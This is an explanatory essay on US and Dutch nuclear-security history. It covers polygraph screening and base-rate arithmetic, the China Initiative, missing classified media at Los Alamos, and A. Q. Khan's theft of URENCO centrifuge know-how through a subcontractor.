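In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 China Initiative cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many cases were still pending or involved people outside the United States. The high share of defendants of Chinese heritage doesn't prove bias, since China may well recruit disproportionately among people with ties to it. But a program that chooses its targets by their ties to one country will tend to bring prosecutors weak cases against people with those ties.

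Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the program in February 2022. Like Bellows, he said he had found no racial bias in the decisions he reviewed. But he thought grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar program under a new name, but the Senate did not pass it. House members tried again in 2025 through the Justice Department's spending bill.

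## Screening a whole workforce for a few spies

In March 1999, the month Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, the Energy Department began its first polygraph screening program. A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while he answers yes-or-no questions. If he reacts more strongly to the questions that matter, such as whether he has spied, than to the others, examiners treat that as a sign of lying. The department had long used the polygraph to investigate particular incidents, and now it was also testing people whom nobody suspected of anything.

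Nearly all of the people screened were loyal. In such a group, even a fairly accurate test will flag far more innocent people than spies, because so few of the people tested are spies.

### The arithmetic of rare spies

In November 2000 the Energy Department hired the National Academies to review the science of the polygraph. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), includes an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The base rate, meaning the share of employees who are spies, is therefore 1 in 1,000.

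The committee gave its hypothetical test an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

Examiners also have to choose a threshold for how strong a reaction must be before they flag it. At a strict threshold they flag even fairly weak reactions, which catches more spies but also more innocent people. The first four rows of this table are the committee's figures, and the last two come from dividing those figures.

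| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Bayes' theorem is the general rule for such calculations. To find the chance that a flagged person is a spy, multiply the base rate by the chance that the test flags a spy, then divide by the chance that it flags anyone at all. In the formula, P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given":

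P(spy | flag) = P(flag | spy) × P(spy) ÷ [P(flag | spy) × P(spy) + P(flag | loyal) × P(loyal)]

At the strict threshold the test flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees:

0.80 × 0.001 ÷ [0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999] ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent

In this example, someone who fails the test is 99.5 percent likely to be innocent, even though the test catches 80 percent of spies. It is easy to mistake that 80 percent for the chance that someone who fails is a spy.

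Someone who fails the same test in a criminal investigation is much more likely to be guilty. The National Research Council also imagined 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. A police examiner could therefore have had good results with the polygraph and still be wrong to recommend it for screening.

Changing the assumptions a little doesn't help much. If there were 20 spies instead of 10, the strict test would catch 16 and still flag about 100 loyal employees for each spy caught. The committee thought the actual proportion of spies was very low, noting that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history.

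The lenient threshold avoids most of the false alarms, but passing the test only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

### How accurate is the polygraph?

The committee chose 0.90 to be generous and did not expect real screening to do so well. The 57 studies it relied on all tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and showed that the polygraph could separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection." The committee thought even these results were almost certainly too favorable, partly because examiners, the people they test and the circumstances vary much more in real investigations than in a laboratory. Most of the relevant studies were also below the quality that federal science agencies normally require for funding.

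Screening is harder because the questions are vague. An employee usually knows whether he took a particular file home yesterday, but he may not know whether he has "ever" revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Even if he answers truthfully, he could react strongly because he is thinking of a careless remark to his wife. The committee found only one field study of actual screening, which was flawed, and the committee also worried that spies could learn to control their reactions.

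Supporters dispute this. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* cites the American Polygraph Association, which points to 80 research projects that found accuracy between 80 and 98 percent and sees no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening. Most of those projects also studied specific incidents. Even if the test were 98 percent accurate for both spies and loyal employees, testing the same 10,000 people would flag about 200 loyal employees along with the 10 spies.

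Agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of the 8,784 people it tested, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or revealed something of substance. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the Bureau tested about 700 of its staff, and less than 1 percent had results it could not resolve. The committee estimated that three such tests during Hanssen's 15 years of spying would probably not have caught him in time to prevent considerable damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

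The committee concluded that polygraph screening gave the Energy Department an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It also warned that officials who trusted the test too much might relax other precautions. The department was already taking that risk by giving some people interim clearances, based partly on a polygraph, before finishing their background checks.

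### The case for testing anyway

Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, accepted much of this criticism but still wanted to keep the polygraph. His best argument was that people confess during the tests. McSlarrow (2003), in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, told a Senate committee that employees of several agencies had admitted giving secrets to foreign intelligence officers, hiding contacts with them or planning to spy. He said agencies had also caught job applicants sent by foreign governments.

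An admission is much more useful than a polygraph chart, because investigators can check it. A 1983 congressional study found that officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted than about their test results. But McSlarrow gave no numbers, and his examples don't show how many of the same people would have made admissions in an ordinary interview.

Many admissions also concern minor matters. Brian O'Neill, who worked for the CIA for 27 years, writes in the Hindustan Times article *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that examiners' hints have led strong applicants to volunteer small security lapses or drug use from decades earlier.

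McSlarrow's other main argument was deterrence. The National Research Council agreed that the polygraph probably discourages some violations, and that random tests probably do so better than predictable ones, but it found very little research on this. The effect depends on people believing that the test works. The prospect of a test might have frightened off an inexperienced volunteer like Theodore Hall, but trained agents may be harder to deter because their foreign intelligence service can tell them how often spies pass.

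McSlarrow compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which may be false but is still worth investigating. The comparison is reasonable at the lenient threshold, which would give investigators 41 people to look into. The strict threshold would give them 1,606, and the officials who looked for the source of the W-88 leak had not handled even seventy names well. Doctors can screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test if they can retest the patients it flags with a more accurate one. No such second test exists for spies, so the follow-up is a long investigation that may never fully clear an innocent person. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years.

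### What the Energy Department does now

Congress expanded the screening program twice before the National Academies finished their review. After the first expansion, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December 1999 that testing 800 people would be enough, but Congress expanded it again the next year. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service and McSlarrow.

| Date | Decision or proposal | People covered |
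|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | First screening program | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department's proposed expansion | 3,000 |
| Fall 1999 | First expansion by Congress | 13,000 |
| 2000 | Second expansion by Congress | Over 20,000 |
| September 2003 | McSlarrow's proposal | About 4,500, plus random tests from a pool of about 6,000 |
| 2006 | Final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 expected tests in 2006–2007 |

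In December 2001 Congress told the department to design a new program that took the Academies' findings into account. In April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the old program, citing the Iraq war and terrorism. Scientists at the weapons laboratories had opposed the tests from the start, and now senators from both parties objected. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico, warned that false confidence "can be the real danger to national security." McSlarrow announced a smaller program that September.

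The Department of Energy went further in its final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), which ended general polygraph screening that had no specific cause. Several commenters on the draft wanted to abolish the tests entirely, but the department replied that it couldn't because Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph program.

That rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. People with access to the most sensitive information undergo a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, which is mainly a review of their files. The department may add a polygraph test in these situations:

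- The evaluation turns up specific signs of hidden ties to a foreign power or terrorists.
- The person is going to work with or for another agency that requires a test.
- A random draw selects the person. The pool includes system administrators with access to classified computers.
- The department is investigating a particular incident with a foreign connection.

Someone who refuses a polygraph test about a particular incident normally loses access to the protected information, and the department reviews their clearance. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* bars officials from punishing anyone or recommending against their access solely because of a polygraph result.

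Testing people only when there is a specific reason to suspect them raises the proportion of spies among those tested, so a failed test is stronger evidence of spying. Spies are still rare among people tested at random, so only deterrence and the admissions people make during testing can justify random tests.

The Pentagon has recently moved in the other direction. In October 2025 aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed random polygraph tests for more than 5,000 people, according to Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), an opinion piece that harshly criticizes the idea. In 2026 the department tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff to find out who had told reporters about munitions shortages, according to press reports collected in The Straits Times' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over classified stockpiles leak*.

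The leak inquiry has better odds than a random search, since the examiners can ask about a particular event. If exactly one of the 50 is the leaker and the test performs like the committee's strict one, it would flag about eight innocent people, and each person it flagged would have roughly a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. If the leaker is not among the 50, everyone it flags is innocent.

### Nationality and ethnicity as warning signs

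The same arithmetic applies when investigators use a person's background as the test. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 employees belong to one national or ethnic group, and spying is more common in that group than in the workforce as a whole. Nobody knows the real rates, so these numbers are only an illustration.

| Group's rate compared with the average | Spies in the group | Chance that a member is a spy | Spies a filter on the group would miss |
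|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 2 | 0.2% | 8 |
| Five times | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Ten times | 10 | 1% | 0 |

Even if members were five times as likely as the average employee to be spies, 995 of the 1,000 would be innocent, and half the spies would be outside the group. In this example, members could be at most ten times as likely, because every spy would then be a member. In that case, 990 of the 1,000 would still be innocent.

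If members of the group spy at five times the average rate, belonging to it is about as strong a sign of guilt as failing the strict polygraph test. The Energy Department's rules do not let officials deny someone access on a polygraph result alone, and ancestry should not count for more than that when it is no stronger a sign.

Combining the two signs adds less than it seems to. If they were independent, a member of the group who failed the strict test would have about a 2.5 percent chance of being a spy. But the National Research Council found some evidence that truthful people can react the way examiners expect liars to react if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. Suspicion of a group could therefore make its innocent members more likely to fail, and officials might then take those failures as confirmation of the suspicion.

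A filter on foreign birth would also have missed four of five Soviet sources at the wartime bomb sites, because Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were all born in the United States. It would have flagged the fifth, Fuchs, but as a German, even though he spied for the Soviet Union. Nationality would have been a better guide to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who took enrichment designs for Pakistan. Investigators could have learned more from what individuals had done, such as Koval's eight years in the Soviet Union.

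The calculation doesn't show whether some states concentrate their recruiting on particular groups, as FBI agents have long believed China does. If the agents are right, a laboratory has good reason to explain to China's likely targets how recruiters approach people and how to report an approach.

The calculation also leaves out how much power a foreign government has over its own citizens. According to MeriTalk, former Energy Department official Paul Dabbar argued at a congressional hearing that Chinese law requires all Chinese citizens to hand over information when the state demands it. This is a reason to treat foreign citizenship differently from ethnicity, since an American of Chinese descent who has never been a Chinese citizen has no such legal duty. But he could still be pressured through relatives in China.

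A small chance of guilt can also justify a minor precaution. Since April 2025, U.S. law has required a background review before citizens of certain countries enter the non-public parts of nuclear weapons sites. Officials check their names against intelligence and FBI records, and Congress thinks this should take no more than 15 days. A short check before a visit harms an innocent person far less than losing a job or spending years under investigation.

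Some members of Congress want to go much further. A bill described by the Washington Free Beacon (2026) in August would keep Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals out of all 17 Energy Department national laboratories unless the department and the FBI expressly cleared them. Many of those laboratories do mostly unclassified research, so the bill would exclude more people to protect less sensitive work. The Biden administration had objected even to a narrower ban on Chinese and Russian visitors at the weapons laboratories. According to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, the administration said that ban would make it much harder to work with experts from those countries on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

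## Lost disks and drives at the weapons labs

The weapons laboratories also protect secrets by keeping track of the disks, drives and papers that hold them. In 1999, Wen Ho Lee's tapes showed how much copied weapons data one person could carry by hand. Los Alamos had three more public failures over the next seven years. Two hard drives disappeared in 2000, staff searched in 2004 for two disks that had never existed, and in 2006 local police found classified files in the home of a contractor's employee.

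When someone makes a classified disk, a custodian gives it a barcode and enters the number in an inventory. The disk stays in a vault, and anyone who borrows it signs it out. The custodian regularly checks that every listed disk is there and keeps a log of destroyed disks. If a disk is missing, the custodian should be able to tell from that log whether it was destroyed, and from the sign-out log who had it last.

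In late 2003, Los Alamos held more than 80,000 pieces of removable media, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. The University of California, which ran the laboratory for the government, required an inventory at least once a year.

### Two hard drives behind a copier

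The drives that vanished in 2000 belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of specialists who find and disarm nuclear devices. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fit into a laptop. The data on them could have helped a hostile country or group design a nuclear weapon.

On May 7, 2000, as a wildfire approached, a team member went to move an emergency kit to a safer vault and found that the locked bag for its drives was empty. He took drives from another kit to replace them, according to testimony reported in Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000). The fire closed the laboratory the next day. Staff returned on May 22 and began searching two days later. The Energy Department's rules required a report within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not learn of the loss until about June 1. On June 16 investigators found both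 drives behind a photocopier down the hall, in a room they had already searched repeatedly.

The main failure was that people did not have to sign the drives out. Representative Fred Upton told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that 26 people could enter the vault freely and take the drives without leaving any written record. Some employees later argued that the drives were not "missing" until May 30, when they established that nobody had taken them to another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this excuse. A sign-out log would have shown on May 7 whether anyone had taken the drives for that purpose.

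Officials told Congress that someone had counted the drives on April 7 (Los Angeles Times, 2000), but the FBI thought they had probably disappeared in March (Route Fifty, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, 2000). If the FBI was right, the April inventory recorded missing drives as present.

Two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, reviewed the case for the President. They could not determine whether the drives had been lost, misplaced or stolen, or had been behind the copier all along (*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000)). Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in June that there was no evidence of espionage, and he ordered that classified drives be encrypted (Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000)). The FBI had also found no sign of copying by then, but a careful person can copy a drive without changing anything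 on it. In 2004 the Sun Journal still described the case as unsolved.

The university suspended six managers with pay, and the laboratory moved two team members to jobs without access to secrets. Baker and Hamilton considered the damage to morale and productivity the most worrying known consequence. They found that employees had become less candid with inspectors after the Lee case because they feared prosecution. They recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that people would report mistakes. One official suggested that whoever had the drives was afraid to come forward and dropped them behind the copier (Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*), in which case fear of punishment had made the case harder to solve.

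### Two disks that never existed

In December 2003 Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks. Officials said staff might have destroyed them as planned without logging it (Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*). Another item due for destruction was missing in May 2004. An inventory on July 7 showed that two more disks were gone.

A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped work with removable media on July 15 and nearly all other work on July 16. Staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). The department also halted work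 with removable media at its other sites until each site had counted the media it held.

In January 2005 the department concluded that someone had recorded barcodes for two disks that never existed, and the FBI agreed (NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*). An inventory should have exposed the mistake, but two employees had signed a sheet confirming that the disks were there when they hadn't counted anything. The laboratory fired both employees and said it might have solved the mystery quickly if they had done the count (SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*).

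The department also cut the university's fee for 2004 and called this the largest financial penalty ever imposed on a national laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (2005) gives the cut as $5.1 million and SpaceWar as $5.8 million. The higher figure fits better with the newspaper's report that the university kept about a third of its $8.7 million fee.

### What the shutdown cost

Nearly all low-risk work, such as administration and unclassified computing, had restarted by mid-August 2004. Most of the riskiest work, including work with removable media, restarted between October 2004 and February 2005, and some did not return to normal until May 2005.

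Nobody knows how much the shutdown cost, because the laboratory did not have employees record the time they spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, estimated at most $370 million. The estimates differed mainly because the two organizations treated partly restarted units differently.

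| Work restarted | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by the overseers' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The overseers' method overstates the cost, since most people were back at work long before their whole unit restarted. But the laboratory left out some administrative costs, and including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. Other Energy Department sites reported spending $13.2 million on their own halts. The government reimbursed the university for almost all of its costs, though it disputed $14.3 million.

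The shutdown also delayed a design review for refurbishing a submarine warhead by three months, and Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 neutron generators for nuclear weapons because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Rankin's *Los Alamos science on hold* reported that gene sequencing and climate modeling stopped too. Almost all the major programs caught up by September 2005, though some of the weapons programs did so by dropping less important tests or leaving scientists less time to analyze results.

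### Classified files in a contractor's home

Jessica Quintana worked for a subcontractor that was scanning classified documents into a searchable archive. On July 27, 2006, she printed some of them, copied others to a thumb drive, and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). Police found the drive on October 17, during a drug investigation of her roommate. No inventory could have revealed the loss, because the thumb drive had never been listed and the original files were still in place.

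In 1999, after the Lee case, the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified devices. But *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, an inquiry by Friedman, the department's inspector general, found that nobody had disabled the USB ports on the classified computers in the room where Quintana worked. The department had never made the secretary's order part of its permanent policy.

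The laboratory had also bought locking racks for such computers, but decided that racks inside vaults did not need to be locked because the computers held no removable media. The policy protected existing disks, but anyone with a thumb drive could copy data onto it. Quintana also had access to a printer she did not need for her job, in a room so noisy that coworkers could not hear it running.

Supervision was weak as well. The officer responsible for the network's security told the inspectors that the network covered 22 square miles and that he or she had not known about the scanning project. In survey replies from most of the laboratory's organizations, 62 percent of the security officers identified could have been supervising their own work.

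Quintana had taken the files home to catch up on her work, according to Swartz in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received two years' probation. The Energy Department imposed a $3 million fine on the University of California and a $300,000 fine on the consortium that had replaced it in June 2006 (SC Magazine's *Energy Department hits university with fine over Los Alamos breach*).

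### Fewer disks and closed ports

Los Alamos's main reform was to keep far fewer disks, so that fewer could be lost. It moved files from the disks to its classified network and destroyed the disks. The figures are from GAO, the last of them from its *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

| Time | Pieces of removable media |
|---|---|
| Late 2003 | Over 80,000 |
| Before the July 2004 shutdown | About 35,000 |
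| March 2005 | 20,000 |
| March 2008 | About 4,300 |

During the shutdown the laboratory also gathered its remaining media into 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. A full-time custodian has less reason to sign for a count that never happened than a scientist who considers counting a chore.

Some staff worked on diskless computers, which have no drives to lose and use files on the network, but may still have ports. According to Friedman, a member of a laboratory discussion group on diskless computers warned in the spring of 2006 that anyone could easily connect a storage device to an open port and copy files onto it. Quintana copied files in much the same way a few months later. Afterward, the laboratory reported that it had secured virtually all the vulnerable ports and was collecting flash drives. By 2008 it had also removed the functions that let people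 create or copy removable media on classified computers. This is a stronger protection than a rule against copying because it doesn't depend on each employee obeying.

In 2008 GAO acknowledged this progress but doubted that it would last. A July 2007 order from the energy secretary had forced many of the improvements, but its requirements would end in December 2008. The laboratory still stored some classified weapon parts in unapproved containers, and the department's inspector general had found in 2007 that the laboratory was not tracking all of them.

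The consortium's pay gave it little reason to improve security. Despite the Quintana case, it earned nearly 90 percent of a $2.7 million fee for security performance in fiscal year 2007, though it lost much of a separate fee for leadership. For 2008, almost all of the security fee depended on tasks such as publishing policies and issuing plans, which the laboratory could complete without making its secrets any safer.

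### Was the shutdown worse than the fault?

The shutdown did far more harm than the supposed loss of the two disks. The response cost well over $100 million, and no secrets had been lost because the disks had never existed. But Nanos did not know that in July 2004, and he was also responding to dangerous working conditions. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the previous year, including one in which a crane hit a power line and nearly killed workers. Reviews during the shutdown found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, over 400 of which needed fixing before work could restart.

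This is a good case for stopping hazardous experiments and work with classified media, but a much weaker one for stopping everything, since 341 of the laboratory's 384 activities were low-risk. The government's site manager and the laboratory's managers had already discussed a series of shutdowns at individual facilities, but they had not agreed on a plan.

The long-term security benefits also look modest. Only about a fifth of the reduction in removable media between 2003 and 2008 came during the shutdown. The ports in the room where Quintana later worked were still open after the reviews. The shutdown also helped delay a federal inspection of the laboratory's classified computers. These inspections normally took place every two years, but there had not been one for about four years when police found Quintana's files. A narrower halt would probably have achieved most of the same improvements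 at a much lower cost.

### Mistakes that look like espionage

When a disk is missing, someone may have stolen it, mislaid it, or made an error in the records. Most cases are probably mistakes, because careless employees far outnumber spies, but investigators still need to know whether a particular disk ever existed, whether anyone destroyed it and who had it last. Los Alamos could not promptly establish whether the disks reported missing in 2004 had ever existed, or who had last had the drives that went missing in 2000. Investigators could be more confident in Quintana's case because they recovered the files and she admitted taking them.

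Frequent mistakes also make it easier for a spy to go unnoticed. When the ten disks went missing in December 2003, officials said an initial review had found no threat to national security, although they did not know where the disks were. They may well have been right, but the same response could have helped an employee who had stolen a disk avoid suspicion.

Better inventories solve only part of this problem, because a spy can borrow a drive, copy it and return it before the next count. To detect that, a laboratory also has to record who opens and copies its files, and someone has to follow up on anything unusual, which nobody did in Lee's case.

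## A. Q. Khan and access through a subcontractor

Jessica Quintana, who carried classified files home from Los Alamos, worked for a subcontractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, also worked for one, a Dutch research firm that gave him access to the European uranium industry's secrets in the 1970s. He then ran a uranium enrichment plant in Pakistan, and later sold the enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

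The secrets belonged to URENCO, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in 1971 to develop gas centrifuges and sell enriched uranium. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if operators enrich the uranium further, material for bombs, so the Treaty of Almelo made the three governments responsible for protecting the company's know-how (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). But the Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), which had a plant in Almelo, contracted some of its research to outside firms. One was FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that belonged to a large engineering group.

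### How Khan got in

FDO hired Khan in May 1972, the year he received his doctorate in Belgium, to work on strengthening the centrifuge's metal parts. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, the Dutch authorities vetted him with a questionnaire. He wrote that he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon, and that his South African wife was Dutch. Within a week of starting work he visited the Almelo plant. He had no clearance for it, but his employers agreed to this and many later visits, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

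It is still unclear what Khan was cleared to see. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, contains two versions. In one, his clearance for URENCO work went no higher than "restricted," a low grade, and managers gave him secret papers because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret material, but a security officer had failed to tell the three governments' joint committee, which had to approve anyone from a fourth country. The officer was later made to retire. Either way, the British and Germans never had a chance to object. The rule that should have stopped Khan existed, but it depended on one person passing on his name.

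FDO was also badly placed to police itself, because the person who hired its staff was also supposed to question those hires. Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), a Dutch archive on nuclear power, shows from the annexes to an official report that FDO's head of personnel was also its security inspector.

Officials also wrongly assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see information useful for making bomb fuel. The vetting system protected state secrets in general, and nobody had designed it to check whether an employee's home country might want a bomb. Judging by the British file, officials may not have seen Pakistan as such a country in the mid-1970s.

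### Translations, notes and suppliers

Khan got his best opportunity in 1974, when UCN needed Dutch translations of German papers on an advanced centrifuge. Khan, who had studied in West Berlin, could read them, and he spent 16 days on the translation. He also worked for some days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box," and he could enter the production area, where people saw him carrying a writing pad. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed plant with a snack shop in the centrifuge building. Workers without full clearance regularly passed through, so Khan and his writing pad did not stand out.

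FDO let Khan take documents home to translate, and his wife helped him. The firm's inventory listed reports translated "by Mr. or Mrs. Khan," so FDO knew someone with no job on the project was reading them. A Dutch official told Time that Khan used the German papers to compile a complete list of the plant's subcontractors and suppliers.

Evidence in the British file suggests that Khan did not take the job in 1972 in order to spy. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, less than three years after defeating Pakistan in a war, and later that year Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. If he decided to spy only in 1974, even thorough vetting in 1972 would have found nothing. A review after the Indian test might have done better, because the test gave a Pakistani with access to enrichment secrets an obvious new reason to take them.

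### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, was a colleague and friend of Khan's. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Khan also offered him free trips to Pakistan. Veerman tried several times to warn his employers, according to the Dutch interior ministry's inquiry, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021).

| Date | Veerman's warning | Response |
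|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Two anonymous calls to a director's secretary at FDO's parent company | None that he noticed |
| 1976 | Cautious remarks to his supervisor, who was friendly with Khan | None recorded |
| September 1976 | A detailed account to the parent company's directors, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, in the room | No prosecution |
| Mid-1977 | A letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret material, shown to FDO's management | Advice to burn it, by Veerman's account |

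Veerman refused to give up the letter. In October 1977 FDO asked for official permission to dismiss him, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job on July 1, 1978.

Two official bodies later seemed to disagree about why FDO dismissed Veerman. In 1986 the national ombudsman found that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD. In 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it likely that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports. Both may be right, because the ombudsman was judging the security service, while the Authority was judging the employer and had no power to investigate the state's role.

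Veerman also said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about thirty times and pressed him to keep quiet. The ministry found records of three BVD interviews and one with the police, and no proof of intimidation. But much of the evidence had disappeared by then, including the file of the criminal case against Khan. Veerman had died that February, and the ministry still called it tragic that recognition had taken so long.

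It is doubtful that the Dutch could have stopped Khan by listening to Veerman, because Veerman's first detailed warning on record came about nine months after Khan had left the country, although Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had spoken up earlier. If he hadn't felt he had to be anonymous in 1975, the parent company could have asked him, while Khan was still in the country, what he had seen. Acting on the 1976 warning could not have recovered what Khan had already learned, but it could have made it much harder for him to get more.

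### A quiet removal and a failed prosecution

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO because he was asking about technical matters outside his own work. But the British file records no concerns before 1975. If the Carnegie chronology is right, Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan when Almelo gave him the German papers to translate, and either did not know about it or did nothing to prevent it.

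In 1975 a security official at the Dutch economics ministry had Khan taken off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no grounds for further action. That December Khan left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back to his job. He continued to write to people at URENCO and its contractors asking for more information, and could still travel to the Netherlands.

The Dutch government did not tell its partners for about four years. In December 1979, a British MP asked why it had kept silent "for four long years" (Hansard, 1979). A month later, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that she had made her concern very clear to her Dutch counterpart (Hansard, 1980). When the BVD tried to interview Khan's wife in 1979, she had already left the country, and a long conversation with his brother produced almost nothing new.

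A Dutch government working group looked into the affair that year. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that by July 1979 officials knew Khan had been in a position to copy the 4M, then a very advanced centrifuge. But the government's published version of the report stated that the group could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately kept secret data or passed it to a foreign power (Kernenergie in Nederland).

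On November 14, 1983, an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because prosecutors had sent the summons to the wrong address. Prosecutors closed the case in 1986. In a 2006 debate in the Dutch lower house, Justice Minister Piet Hein Donner defended closing the case, saying Pakistan would never have extradited Khan. Krista van Velzen, an opposition member, replied that Khan had since visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with permission. Donner's argument explains why a second trial looked pointless in 1986, but not why officials later let Khan visit.

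### What Pakistan gained from him

In July 1976 Pakistan set up an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and Khan ran it. Accounts differ on how much the laboratory relied on URENCO's documents.

Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, said in the 2006 debate that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only his knowledge of URENCO's suppliers and his contacts with them. This is hard to accept, because international inspectors had by then found centrifuges in Iran and Libya, supplied by Khan's network, that closely resembled early URENCO designs. Khan might have reconstructed some details from his notes and translations, but a good copy of the drawings would have been as useful as the originals.

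Brinkhorst was more convincing about the suppliers. His government withheld some of the 1979 report because it named UCN's suppliers and important parts of the centrifuge plant, information he compared to a shopping list. If the list was still worth hiding after 27 years, it must have been very useful in 1976. Pakistan had little of the industry needed to make centrifuge parts, but Khan could tell its buyers which firms made each part and what to ask for. According to the British file, Pakistan bought electrical inverters and about 6,200 special steel tubes. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, gives the number of tubes as 6,500. Khan visited the tube maker's factory himself.

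His training made both kinds of information more valuable. As a metallurgist, he could judge whether a substitute steel would work. He had also made friends in Europe as a student and at work, including Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who sold him equipment for decades. Slebos later said on television that he agreed in principle with Pakistan having the bomb. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, for export offenses.

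But Khan did not build the program alone. *Eating Grass* (2012), a history of the Pakistani bomb by the former army officer Feroz Hassan Khan, describes a centrifuge project that the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had begun before A. Q. Khan came home. Other scientists, including the physicist G. D. Alam, worked out how to make the centrifuges run. The Commission also developed its own bomb design. Even with European designs and parts, Kahuta did not produce weapons-grade uranium until the early or mid-1980s. Like the Soviet engineers who copied the American plutonium bomb, the Pakistanis had to gain the practical know-how themselves.

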